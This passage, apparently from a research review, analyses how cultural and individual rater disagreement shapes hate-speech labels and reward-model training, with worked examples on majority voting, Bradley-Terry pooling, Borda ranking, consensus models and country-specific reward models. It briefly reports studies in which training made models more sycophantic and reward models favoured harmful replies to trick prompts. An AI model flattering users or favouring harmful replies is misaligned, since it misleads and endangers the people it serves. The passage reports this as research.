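Davani and colleagues stress that a rater's own level of moral concern mattered more than the country's average, which had no significant effect. Their estimate for a country's average level of care was larger than the one for a rater's own, at 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data therefore show that moral concerns matter within countries, but not how much they explain differences between countries.

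About 6% of answers from North America, Oceania and Western Europe were "I do not understand this message", compared with 2% to 4% from other regions. This is odd, since the comments were in English. Perhaps people working in a second language were less willing to admit confusion. If so, some of their labels reflect a misunderstanding rather than a judgement of offensiveness.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared hate speech labels from five English-speaking countries: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts. Five raters from each country labelled each post "hate" or "non-hate", and the majority decided that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts.

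Much of the disagreement behind the 56.2% figure would have occurred without any cultural difference. Panels of five raters drawn at random, regardless of country, agreed with each other about 81% of the time. If five such panels agree in pairs that often, all five must agree on between 53% and 68% of posts, a range that includes 56.2%.

The comparison between pairs of countries is better evidence. On average, two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts, slightly less than the random panels did. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, more than chance would predict, and Singapore and South Africa on only 74.0%. This variation in both directions suggests that nationality matters, but differences in recruitment may explain some of it. Singapore and the United States each had a recruitment platform that no other country used, and Singapore's labels were the most unusual.

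The results from CREHate also depend on how researchers group countries. Saakyan and colleagues' zones apparently put Singapore and South Africa together, although these two countries agreed least of any pair in the dataset. Quadrant predicted the ratings, but zone alone did not.

To find out why countries disagreed, Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. The most common specific reason was sarcasm, followed by raters' personal views on divisive topics. Two researchers judged these reasons from the posts, without asking the raters. If they are right, many disagreements began with different understandings of what a post meant, before raters decided whether it was hateful.

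The study of harm severity, by Jiang and colleagues (2021), covered Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Raters judged how upsetting 66 harmful topics were, from "not at all" to "extremely". Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone predicted these ratings too. Counting any answer above "not at all" as unsafe would have made every topic unsafe, so they raised the threshold to "very upsetting". Even then, they flagged only two topics. The groups mostly agreed that the topics were upsetting but differed over how much.

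### Groups or individuals?

Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that group membership predicts people's ratings well. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, including D3CODE. Its model also has a term for each rater and each item, but it considers many more possible influences: the raters' characteristics, features of the text such as the number of slurs, and combinations of these. It pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero, so only clear ones remain.

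In two of the datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no rater characteristic remained a predictor by itself. For D3CODE, the researchers split the raters into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only concern about care remained a predictor by itself in both halves. They conclude that variation in labels may come more from individual reactions to certain items than from the raters' characteristics or the items alone.

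This seems to contradict Saakyan and colleagues, who found a clear effect of culture in the same dataset, D3CODE. Maurer and colleagues suggest that an earlier study of one of the other datasets found effects of rater characteristics because its model had no separate term for each rater. That cannot explain the conflict over D3CODE, since Saakyan and colleagues included such a term.

The more likely reason is that the two analyses tested different things. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether six broad zones, taken together, improved on a simple model. Maurer and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each country, with half the raters and alongside many other possible explanations. A real difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points could easily go undetected in the second analysis. Some of it might also be attributed to how much care raters took, which varies between regions.

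The effects that survived suggest that country matters in combination with other factors. In D3CODE, for example, living in Egypt mattered in combination with age and with social status. About 40% of the surviving effects combined a rater characteristic with particular kinds of words. Women, for instance, seemed to give higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution. But only about half of all the surviving effects appeared in both halves of the raters, and the link between living in Egypt and reacting to abusive words appeared in only one half. A company that found such a pattern in its first batch of raters could easily fail to find it in the next.

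PluriHarms, in which 100 Americans each judged 150 prompts, supports a similar conclusion without comparing countries. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. Adding combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. For instance, political differences in ratings were larger among people who had experienced abuse online. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

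The 6.9% should be treated with some caution. The models of traits had a term for each prompt but none for each rater, so each rater's 150 answers counted as separate evidence about that rater's traits. The final model also used 24 predictors to describe differences among only 100 people, so some combinations will seem to matter because of one or two unusual raters. Part of the increase from 2.3% is no doubt real, but a new sample would probably show a smaller one.

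In all these studies, individuals differ more than groups do, but group differences may still matter. A regional shift of 0.3 points is small compared with the differences between individuals. When many people from one region rate an item, though, their individual differences tend to cancel out and the shared shift remains. The share of variance is therefore the right figure for predicting one rater's answer, while the regional shift matters more for predicting how a large panel from one region would judge a borderline comment.

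### Boundaries, severity and scale use

None of these studies was designed to separate differences in category boundaries from differences in severity or scale use, and most of their main results, including the constants for each zone in Saakyan and colleagues' model, could reflect any of the three. Differences in scale use are especially likely to affect the test for sensitive items, because on most graded scales it counts a rating of 1 out of 4 as "unsafe", so a rater who never gives a zero would be counted as rating every item unsafe.

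With a yes-or-no question, as in CREHate, people can't differ in how they use the intermediate points of a scale, but their answers still depend on how readily they say yes. Lee and colleagues compared how often raters in each country labeled the same posts as hate, and found a statistically significant difference in eight of the ten pairs of countries. Raters in the country that used the label more often may have a broader idea of hate speech, or they may just need less convincing.

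D3CODE includes a small experiment on this problem. Half of the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive", which mentioned profanity and rude or vulgar language meant to insult someone. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among these raters, but still clear. Since the definition described only the top of the scale, the reduction could mean that raters came to share an idea of offensiveness, or only that they agreed on when to give a 4. The remaining differences are just as ambiguous, because people can also disagree about what is "rude" or "vulgar".

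Reversals, like the one for spitting and killing in the research on "immoral", are more informative because general strictness or a fondness for high numbers cannot explain them. According to Davani and colleagues, most raters in the Arab region called a comment complaining about transgender athletes and students offensive, while most in the region around India did not. The majorities were reversed for a comment taunting the supporters of a Christian accused of preying on children. But these two comments were among the most disputed of more than 4,500, and a region's result could depend on as few as three people, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

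In D3CODE, the traditional, survival quadrant accounts for 60% of the items flagged as culturally sensitive, the secular, self-expression quadrant for 26%, and the other two for the rest. If one quadrant were simply stricter than the others, it should account for nearly all of the flagged items. The spread is consistent with an overall difference in strictness plus real disagreement about particular content. But random error would also spread the flags across quadrants, and nobody seems to have calculated how many it would produce in each.

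Even a reliable reversal would be ambiguous, because two regions might agree that the comment about transgender students is an insult but disagree about whether it is a serious one. Telling this apart from a disagreement about whether it is an insult at all takes a second measurement, like the harm ratings in the research on "immoral". But the raters in D3CODE judged only offensiveness, those in CREHate only whether a post was hate, and those in the severity study only how upsetting a topic was.

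## What majority votes and a single reward model do to the differences

A company that trains one model on many people's labels has to handle their disagreements. It can put each item to a vote, discard the items that divide people, or keep every label and fit the reward model's scores to all of them. Each method can reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they produce quite different training data when people disagree about a category boundary.

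In a variation on the earlier example, the user who paid for a colleague's leaving present lets the model decide how to answer when someone at work asks who paid. Reply A modestly denies that she paid, and reply B says that she did. Of the available raters, 60% count A as a lie, while the other 40% consider it ordinary modesty and don't call it a lie.

### Voting on each item

If the raters answer "Is reply A a lie?" and the majority decides the label, the result depends on the size of the panel. A single rater picked at random says yes 60% of the time. A panel of five has a majority for yes 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 has one 98% of the time. The large panel removes the smaller group's boundary from the data almost completely, and the final label looks just like one on which everybody agreed. Adding raters is the usual remedy for unreliable labels, and it would be the right one here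 if the 40% had misread the reply rather than drawn the boundary of a lie differently.

Majority voting is especially likely to hide disagreement over the culturally sensitive items in safety datasets, which only one cultural quadrant would call unsafe. A vote across all four quadrants will normally label these items safe.

Voting can also hide the fact that people accept more than one answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). They chose Malaysia, where they expected ethnic, regional, religious and linguistic differences to produce several legitimate answers to the same question. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which depends partly on what a person counts as Malaysia. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but the wider Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963.

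Twenty participants judged AI-written replies to 107 prompts about local matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three participants marked each reply acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority. For example, on a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic reply about corporate practice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business communication. Keeping only the most accepted reply would discard the second.

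The 79% shows that participants were fairly generous, but not that different replies appealed to people with different backgrounds. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they judged. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of such differences, because some defended a losing reply on coherent cultural or practical grounds, but Chua and colleagues give only a few examples.

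They also report that picking one winner made the reply listed first look dominant. It won on 57 prompts and the reply listed second won on 36, although the second was accepted slightly more often overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the tie-breaking rule may explain much of the difference in wins.

The researchers did not train a model. A reward model would not discard the runners-up in this way, because it scores every reply, and a reply that nearly won can score nearly as high as the winner. But it does lose the information about who preferred what.

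### One score for everybody

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that a rater chooses reply B over reply A:

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp is the exponential function. Each reply's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance. A reply that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%.

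Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With one pair of replies, A and B, and many raters, the best-fitting value of B's score minus A's is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that went to B.

The formula has a score for each reply but no term for the rater, so it treats replies that split the vote evenly as about equally good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the model "deliberately minimal" and points out that its main attraction is a simple training objective.

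Suppose the raters have to choose between the denial (A) and the admission (B). Like real raters, they are not perfectly consistent. Those who count A as a lie choose B with probability 0.8. The others find B boastful and choose A with probability 0.9.

| | Share of raters | Probability of choosing B | Score gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count A as a lie | 60% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Don't count A as a lie | 40% | 0.10 | −2.20 |
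| Everyone pooled | 100% | 0.52 | 0.08 |

In the pooled data, B wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52% of the time, so the reward model scores it only 0.08 higher. Raters who all found the two replies almost equally good would produce the same result. The model therefore gives nearly the same reward whether the user admits the good deed or denies it, although both groups think the difference matters a lot.

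### Are the groups' scores comparable?

An alternative is to calculate each group's score gap and then average the gaps, weighted by group size. This gives 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 2.20 = −0.05, which slightly favours A. The 40% choose more consistently than the 60%, just enough to outweigh their smaller numbers.

Averaging the gaps assumes that a gap of 1 means the same thing in both groups. It may not, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, and random answers also lower consistency. Suppose the 60% hold their view as firmly as the 40% hold theirs, but rush and answer a quarter of the questions at random. They would then choose B with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, as in the table. Correcting for the random answers would raise their gap to 2.20, and the average would become 0.44 in favour of B.

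So the same labels can support either reply, depending on what the analyst assumes about the raters. This is another measurement invariance problem, since the two groups may be using different units. Repeating questions could show how often each group answers at random, but not whether someone who always chooses B in one group cares as much as someone who always chooses A in the other.

### Ranking many replies by Borda count

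In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a single reward model ranks the possible replies to a prompt by their Borda count when its input lacks something that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is. They call this missing information "hidden context". A reply's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another reply.

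Borda count is also an old voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. The two definitions produce the same ranking.

Add a reply C, in which the user changes the subject and says she's glad her colleague liked the present. For simplicity, suppose everyone now chooses consistently. The 60% prefer the admission, then the change of subject, then the denial. The 40% prefer the change of subject, then the denial, then the admission.

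| Reply | Points from each of the 60% | Points from each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (denies it) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B (admits it) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C (changes the subject) | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

C gets the highest score, even though 60% of the raters would choose B over it. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks C last. But B would score higher than C if reply A, which nobody ranks first, were not in the data. The candidate replies usually come from whichever models the company has sampled, so the choice of models can influence what the reward model learns about honesty.

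Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the denial to the change of subject, C would drop to 0.8 and B would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn completely at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models have limited data and have to generalise from one reply to another, so they will only approximate the Borda ranking. In a small simulation with artificial preferences, the learned scores followed it closely.

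### When pooling does no harm

Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model ranks replies by their true average score if people's departures from the average are random, follow the same pattern for every reply, and meet a technical condition that most ordinary kinds of noise satisfy. Errors from everyday carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions.

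When groups of raters draw a category's boundary in different places, their scores differ greatly for replies near the boundary, such as a modest denial, and hardly at all for obvious lies or plain truths. When differences are this uneven, no method that learns only from anonymous choices can recover the average score in every case, however much data it has. Knowing which group each rater belongs to would help, though the groups' scores might still not be comparable.

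The researchers illustrate the harm with an imaginary chatbot for students applying to American colleges. Most of its users are from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. A few users need that information badly. Because the reward model learns mainly from how often people choose a reply, it learns to give higher scores to replies that leave the grant out, although including it would do more good on average.

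They also ran a test on real labels from an Anthropic dataset, where raters had compared replies for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in the other. They trained one reward model on each part and another on both, then gave each model pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%.

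The combined model followed neither standard. The standards differed because of the instructions, not culture, but raters who interpret the same instructions differently would produce the same kind of mixture. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it has the same aggregation problem.

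### How a small gap can become a habit

The next stage of training can enlarge B's small lead of 0.08. In this stage, the language model learns to produce replies with higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result multiplies the model's original odds of giving B rather than A by exp(lead / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, a lead of 0.08 makes it give B 69% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.02.

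Real training does not reach this ideal exactly. Errors in the reward model, or a slight preference for longer replies, could also hide a gap that small. But if the gap remains, its direction depends heavily on who the company hired as raters. If 55% of the raters, instead of 60%, counted A as a lie, B would win only 48.5% of the comparisons, and the same training would push the model towards the denial.

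The raters' disagreement could therefore end in several ways:

- *It could be lost.* If the company discards items on which raters disagree too much, the reward model may see few modest denials. It will still have to score them later, and will have to generalise from the clearer cases that remain.
- *It could become a rule that no group holds.* With pooled choices and a strong penalty, the model might admit the good deed in some conversations and deny it in others, for reasons unrelated to what either group thinks about honesty.
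- *It could survive unnoticed as the largest group's boundary.* A large panel's vote, or a weak penalty, could teach the model that modest denials are lies. Nothing in the data would show that 40% of the raters disagreed.

### What happens in trained models

Experiments show that differences between groups of raters can persist in models trained on their ratings, but they provide little evidence so far about culture. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then used DPO to train seven small open models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared.

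Men tended to rate the replies as less toxic than women did. The models trained on men's ratings produced slightly more toxic replies than those trained on women's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, Black participants rated the replies higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them higher than liberals did. The models trained on the ratings of Black or conservative participants scored slightly lower for emotional awareness, by just under 0.05 in each comparison. This may be because training changes a model less when its raters are easily satisfied.

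These results depend on an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored all the models' replies. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check of 50 replies. But the judge also has its own boundary for what counts as "toxic", so a model trained on one group's data may score better only because that group's boundary is closer to the judge's.

Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on German and American ratings. The extended version, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), reports no significant difference between the two countries on any of the five ratings. Both countries are Western and all participants saw definitions of the terms, so the result is weak evidence about more distant cultures.

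The researchers also trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings, each with a different way of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each version reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Way of handling disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's answer | −0.146 |
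| Keep only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that majority votes and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority views. Their results suggest that these methods waste information, but it is less clear that suppressing minority views is what weakens training. Raters disagreed on about 85% of items, so requiring full agreement also left the models with very little data.

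Averaging merges the minority's ratings with everyone else's, yet it worked almost as well as keeping all the individual ratings. It also worked much better than keeping one rater's answer, which should leave just as many items, probably because averaging cancels random mistakes. The test measured how much toxicity fell and did not examine whether a model followed the minority's boundary where the groups disagreed.

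In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) measured how well a single general reward model predicts people's choices in seven PRISM countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. A small general model predicted 58.6% of choices correctly on average, and 62.1% after further training on each country's own choices. With a larger model, the further training raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%.

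This suggests that the general model misses rather little that is specific to a country. Even the larger of these gains may come partly from training on PRISM's conversations, since data from another country might have helped too. But an average over all conversations can hide large errors on the few that involve a disputed category boundary.

### Do training methods make models' concepts more uniform?

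If training suppresses minority boundaries, trained models might show less variety in their concepts. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, using the method that Marti and colleagues used to count versions of concepts such as "finch". They simulated a population by asking each model the same questions many times, either changing its settings or telling it to answer as a particular kind of person. In a separate task, the models chose the colour that best matched a word.

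No model showed as much variety as people did across the tasks. Models trained on preferences generally showed less variety than comparable models without that training, though one model family was a partial exception.

This is only weak evidence about human preference data. Four of the five preference-trained models had learned from AI feedback rather than human choices. The fifth had learned from human choices, but its comparison model gave so many invalid answers that the researchers dropped it from the results. All the models were small and are now old, and the questions were in English. Showing that pooling makes moral concepts more uniform would require repeating the test with raters' choices and with words such as "lie" or "harmful".

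### Can a group's views spread to other topics?

Group differences might also influence a model in ways people wouldn't think to check. If raters from one country prefer a certain style in harmless conversations, a model trained on their ratings might also pick up their political opinions.

A small experiment at Stanford University found no reliable sign of this. The researchers took neutral conversations from PRISM and trained four copies of a very small model, one copy each on the choices of people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, with around 600 pairs of replies per country. They then asked the models survey questions about world affairs and compared the answers with those of people in each country.

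All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion. Their training country made no consistent difference, and the British-trained model even matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the Chilean-trained one. The American and British models differed a little in style. For example, the American one used more colons and the British one used more question marks. But a classifier distinguished their replies with only 53% accuracy, close to guessing.

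With such a small model and so little data, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Oh and colleagues also trained reward models on a wider range of PRISM conversations, including ones on controversial topics, and compared the models with national survey answers. The match improved from 83% to 90% on average across four countries, which they had picked because their training method had worked best there. The improvement was almost the same size in Chile, Mexico and Canada, while Australia's match fell slightly. Such similar gains could reflect a general change in how the models spread their scores over the possible answers. To show that a model had learned Chilean opinions in particular, researchers would need to check that it matched Chileans better than the Mexican and Canadian models did.

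Preferences can spread through unrelated data under other conditions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes training on pairs of replies that seemed unrelated to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. The training still made several models more sycophantic. But a selection method had picked those pairs from a larger dataset because they favoured the trait. Ordinary raters' choices are not selected this way, so a similar effect from a national group of raters would probably be much weaker.

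### The case for aggregation

Much disagreement between raters comes from misreading, haste or replies that are nearly equal in quality, and combining several people's labels reduces the effect of all three. A model that learned from each rater separately would also learn many of their mistakes.

Voting and Borda count also limit how much influence one person can have. A method that gave more weight to stronger preferences would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but it would also help anyone with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

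A single standard is clearly desirable in some cases. If someone asks how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the people at risk have no say in which raters' idea of harm the model follows, and the answer shouldn't depend on the asker's culture. The argument is weaker when a user wants help writing a message that contains a modest denial, because little is at stake and the people who will read it probably share the user's idea of good manners.

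*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. The idea comes from Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining ranked votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly to reward models. It adds that someone with minority preferences about formality, detail and style will get a model that suits them badly on all three.

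The objection is sound, but a company that gives each group its own model also makes a choice about values, because it decides which groups count and which rules apply to all of them. The objection does mean that the company can't treat the majority among its hired raters as a neutral standard. In the example of the leaving present, the 60% may only reflect where the company recruited them. If the company wants one rule about modest denials, it can choose the rule openly and state it in the instructions. Once raters apply the same rule, more of their remaining disagreement will be random, which pooling handles well.

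## Training methods that keep group differences visible

A company can openly choose a rule about modest denials only if it knows its raters disagree about them. Some methods preserve that information by looking for groups of raters who give the same answers, or by estimating how much raters' opinions of a reply vary. Others train separate models for different countries or people.

### Inferring the right answers from agreement

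Cultural consensus theory comes from anthropology, where researchers often question people about a culture without knowing the right answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a way to estimate both the answers and how well each person knows them. The method assumes that people who know the answers will agree with each other, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

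The input is a table of everyone's answers. The basic model assumes that each question has one correct answer within the culture, that people answer independently, and that a given person is equally likely to know the answer to any question. For yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

1. Person i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ (their "competence") and otherwise guesses. Two people then give the same answer with probability DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2.
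2. If two people match on a share m of the questions, 2m − 1 is an estimate of DᵢDⱼ.
3. Every pair of people provides one such equation. Four people make six pairs, which is enough to estimate their four competences.
4. Bayes' theorem then combines everyone's answers to each question, giving more weight to people with higher competence.

The output is an answer key, with a probability for each answer, and a competence for each person.

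As a test, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The method estimated each student's competence without using the correct answers, and its estimates correlated at .93 with the students' real scores. The answer key it produced had one mistake, on a question that most students also got wrong. There is no outside fact to check judgments about a word like "lie" against, so "competence" in that case can only mean agreement with the group.

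The method can also show that a group has no common key. In Guatemala, about two dozen people sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed hot or cold medicines. One key explained the answers about contagion well, but not the answers about medicines. The researchers then tried a subset of 12 people who seemed more alike, but they didn't share a key for medicines either, so a poor fit to one key doesn't mean that there are two.

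### Two answer keys

Sometimes raters have two different answer keys. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan judge whether each of eight statements is a lie. They agree on five clear cases, such as the seller's false claim about the crashed car. Ana and Ben also count the dinner excuse, the praise for a bad meal and the modest denial as lies, but Carla and Dan don't. Each rater has a competence of 0.9 on their own group's key.

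Two people with the same key should match on about 90% of the statements, and two with different keys on about 60%. The table shows the resulting values of 2m − 1.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.81 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Carla | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 0.81 |
| Dan | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 | – |

No single set of competences fits this table. If Ana and Ben each have a competence of 0.9, Carla and Dan would each need about 0.22 to explain why they seldom agree with Ana and Ben. But then Carla and Dan would hardly agree with each other, when in fact they agree as much as Ana and Ben do.

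Fitting a single key to all raters penalises the smaller group. In a large panel where 60% of raters share Ana's key and 40% share Carla's, the best single fit gives the first group a competence of about 0.85 and the second about 0.49. Each vote from the first group then counts more than twice as much as one from the second. The weighting is reducing the influence of people who apply a different definition just as consistently, when it is meant to reduce the influence of people who are guessing.

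Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, solve this by allowing several keys. Their model describes a rating, after converting it to a scale without upper or lower limits, as:

Xᵢₖ = aᵢ(Tₖ + eᵢₖ) + bᵢ

Tₖ is the position of item k in the key of the rater's group, and eᵢₖ is the rater's error. To account for how the rater uses the scale, aᵢ stretches or shrinks the answers and bᵢ shifts them up or down. The model assigns raters to groups using only their ratings, not their countries. The analyst chooses the number of keys by checking how many separate patterns the correlations between raters contain. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) provides a version for scales with a few ordered answers, which are common in rating tasks.

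In simulated data with three keys, 20 raters per key and 30 items, the model of Anders and colleagues put every rater in the right group. But they warn that the correlations may not reveal a key that is very similar to another or that few people hold. This is a problem for studying category boundaries, because groups usually agree on the clear cases. If Ana's and Carla's keys differed on only three of 30 statements, their answers would match on about 82% of the statements, not far below the 90% for people with the same key. Researchers therefore need to include plenty of borderline cases.

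Of the methods in this section, consensus models with several answer keys come closest to testing whether raters share one category system. They need questions about the category itself, such as "Is this a lie?". Romney and colleagues say that purely personal preferences require a different kind of model.

### Predicting answers to new cases

An answer key covers only the items that people have judged. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) replaces it with a formula. A neural network turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represent its features. Each group has its own weight for every number, and the weighted sum is the group's answer. One group's formula might count any untruth as a lie, and another's only untruths that benefit the speaker. The model also estimates the number of groups, using much the same statistical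 assumption that Marti and colleagues used to count versions of "finch".

Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of ratings, including ratings of how funny jokes are, how healthy foods are and first impressions of faces. For items that the model had not seen during training, allowing several groups raised the share of variance it explained from 33% to 41% on average. The best fit always had more than one group, with an average of about five.

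The people in each group answer alike, but they need not share a nationality or anything else we would normally call a culture. The method may also split people into too many groups. It found 12 groups for the jokes, yet predicted ratings of new jokes no better than a model with one group. It needed more than one "culture" even for judgements of how old a face looked. Like this method, most reward models turn a reply into numbers and add them up with weights, so the same approach could in principle give each group its own reward scores. None of the 40 tests involved lies or harmful replies.

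### A spread of scores

Distributional preference learning works with ordinary preference data and does not need to know who made each choice. In place of a single score for each reply, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores, which in the simpler version of their method has an average (μ) and a spread (σ). The probability that reply A beats reply B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

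Φ converts a number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. Training adjusts the averages and spreads to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Simple choices between replies can reveal how widely raters' scores are spread. Suppose everyone finds one reply middling, while some raters love another and others hate it. Both have an average score of 0, but the first has a spread of 0.5 and the second a spread of 3. Raters compare each of these with a good reply that averages 2 and a poor one that averages −2, both with a spread of 0.5.

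| | Beats the good reply | Beats the poor reply |
|---|---|---|
| Middling reply | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Divisive reply | 26% | 74% |

An ordinary reward model would give the middling and divisive replies the same score. The new method can separate them because the divisive reply sometimes beats a good one and sometimes loses to a poor one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between the replies' averages rather than from the spread around each average. That share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The method had therefore detected a division among the raters without any information about which instructions each had followed.

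A developer can use the spread to make a model more cautious, by ranking each reply on the low end of its range of scores. In a second version of the method, which gives probabilities to a fixed set of scores, the harmful reply then scored higher on 13% of trick prompts, down from 32%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%. But ranking this way lets a small group who strongly dislike a reply almost veto it. That is reasonable for dangerous requests, but in the leaving-present example both the denial and the admission are divisive, so the rule would favour changing the subject.

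The spread also doesn't show why raters disagree. Different category boundaries, different weights or a single group of undecided raters could all produce the same anonymous record. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention raters interpreting the instructions differently as one of several possible causes. A large spread is a good reason to look at who chose what, or to ask the raters why.

### Reward models for particular countries

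Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), the method that Oh and colleagues developed, does use the raters' countries. It starts with a general reward model and the choices of people in one country:

1. *Score.* The general model scores both replies in each pair.
2. *Filter.* Keep a pair only if the general model gives the reply that the rater chose less than a certain probability of winning. With a threshold of 50%, only disagreements remain, which was between a third and a half of the data.
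3. *Weight.* Give each remaining pair a weight of exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), up to a maximum of 1. Here r is the general model's score, and a smaller β makes the weight fall faster as the disagreement grows.
4. *Train.* Continue training the general model on the weighted pairs to produce a reward model for the country.

With β at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.90 if the general model scores the rejected reply 0.1 higher than the chosen one, and 0.14 if the gap is 2. Oh and colleagues reason that small disagreements often reflect subtle cultural differences, while large ones are more likely to be errors or extreme views. This is plausible for careless answers, but the weighting would also suppress firm differences in category boundaries. If the general model strongly favoured admitting a good deed, and raters in one country firmly preferred the modest denial, their choices would get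 little weight.

The table shows average accuracy in seven countries with the smaller of two general models. "Disputed pairs" are those where the general model disagreed with the country's raters, so a model that always followed the general model would score 0% on them.

| Training on the country's choices | All pairs | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All choices, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
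| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, adjusted settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone made the model worse than guessing, probably because it learned only from cases where the general model had been wrong. Adding the weights fixed this. The version with adjusted settings has the best overall accuracy, but on disputed pairs it is hardly better than ordinary training. The version above it looks like a better choice for preserving a country's differences, because it matches the country's raters' choices much more often on disputed pairs and loses less than one point of overall accuracy.

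These gains are small. Oh and colleagues tested on about 15% of each country's participants, and some countries may have had only a few dozen participants in total, so a gain of one or two points could reflect the tastes of a few people. The best version improved on the larger general model by only half a point.

They also warn that a disagreement with the general model does not necessarily reflect an authentic cultural value, and that all the conversations were in English. The high-weight pairs they examined often differed in tone, style or depth of explanation, so the results are better evidence about communication styles than about moral categories.

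### What a few native speakers can add

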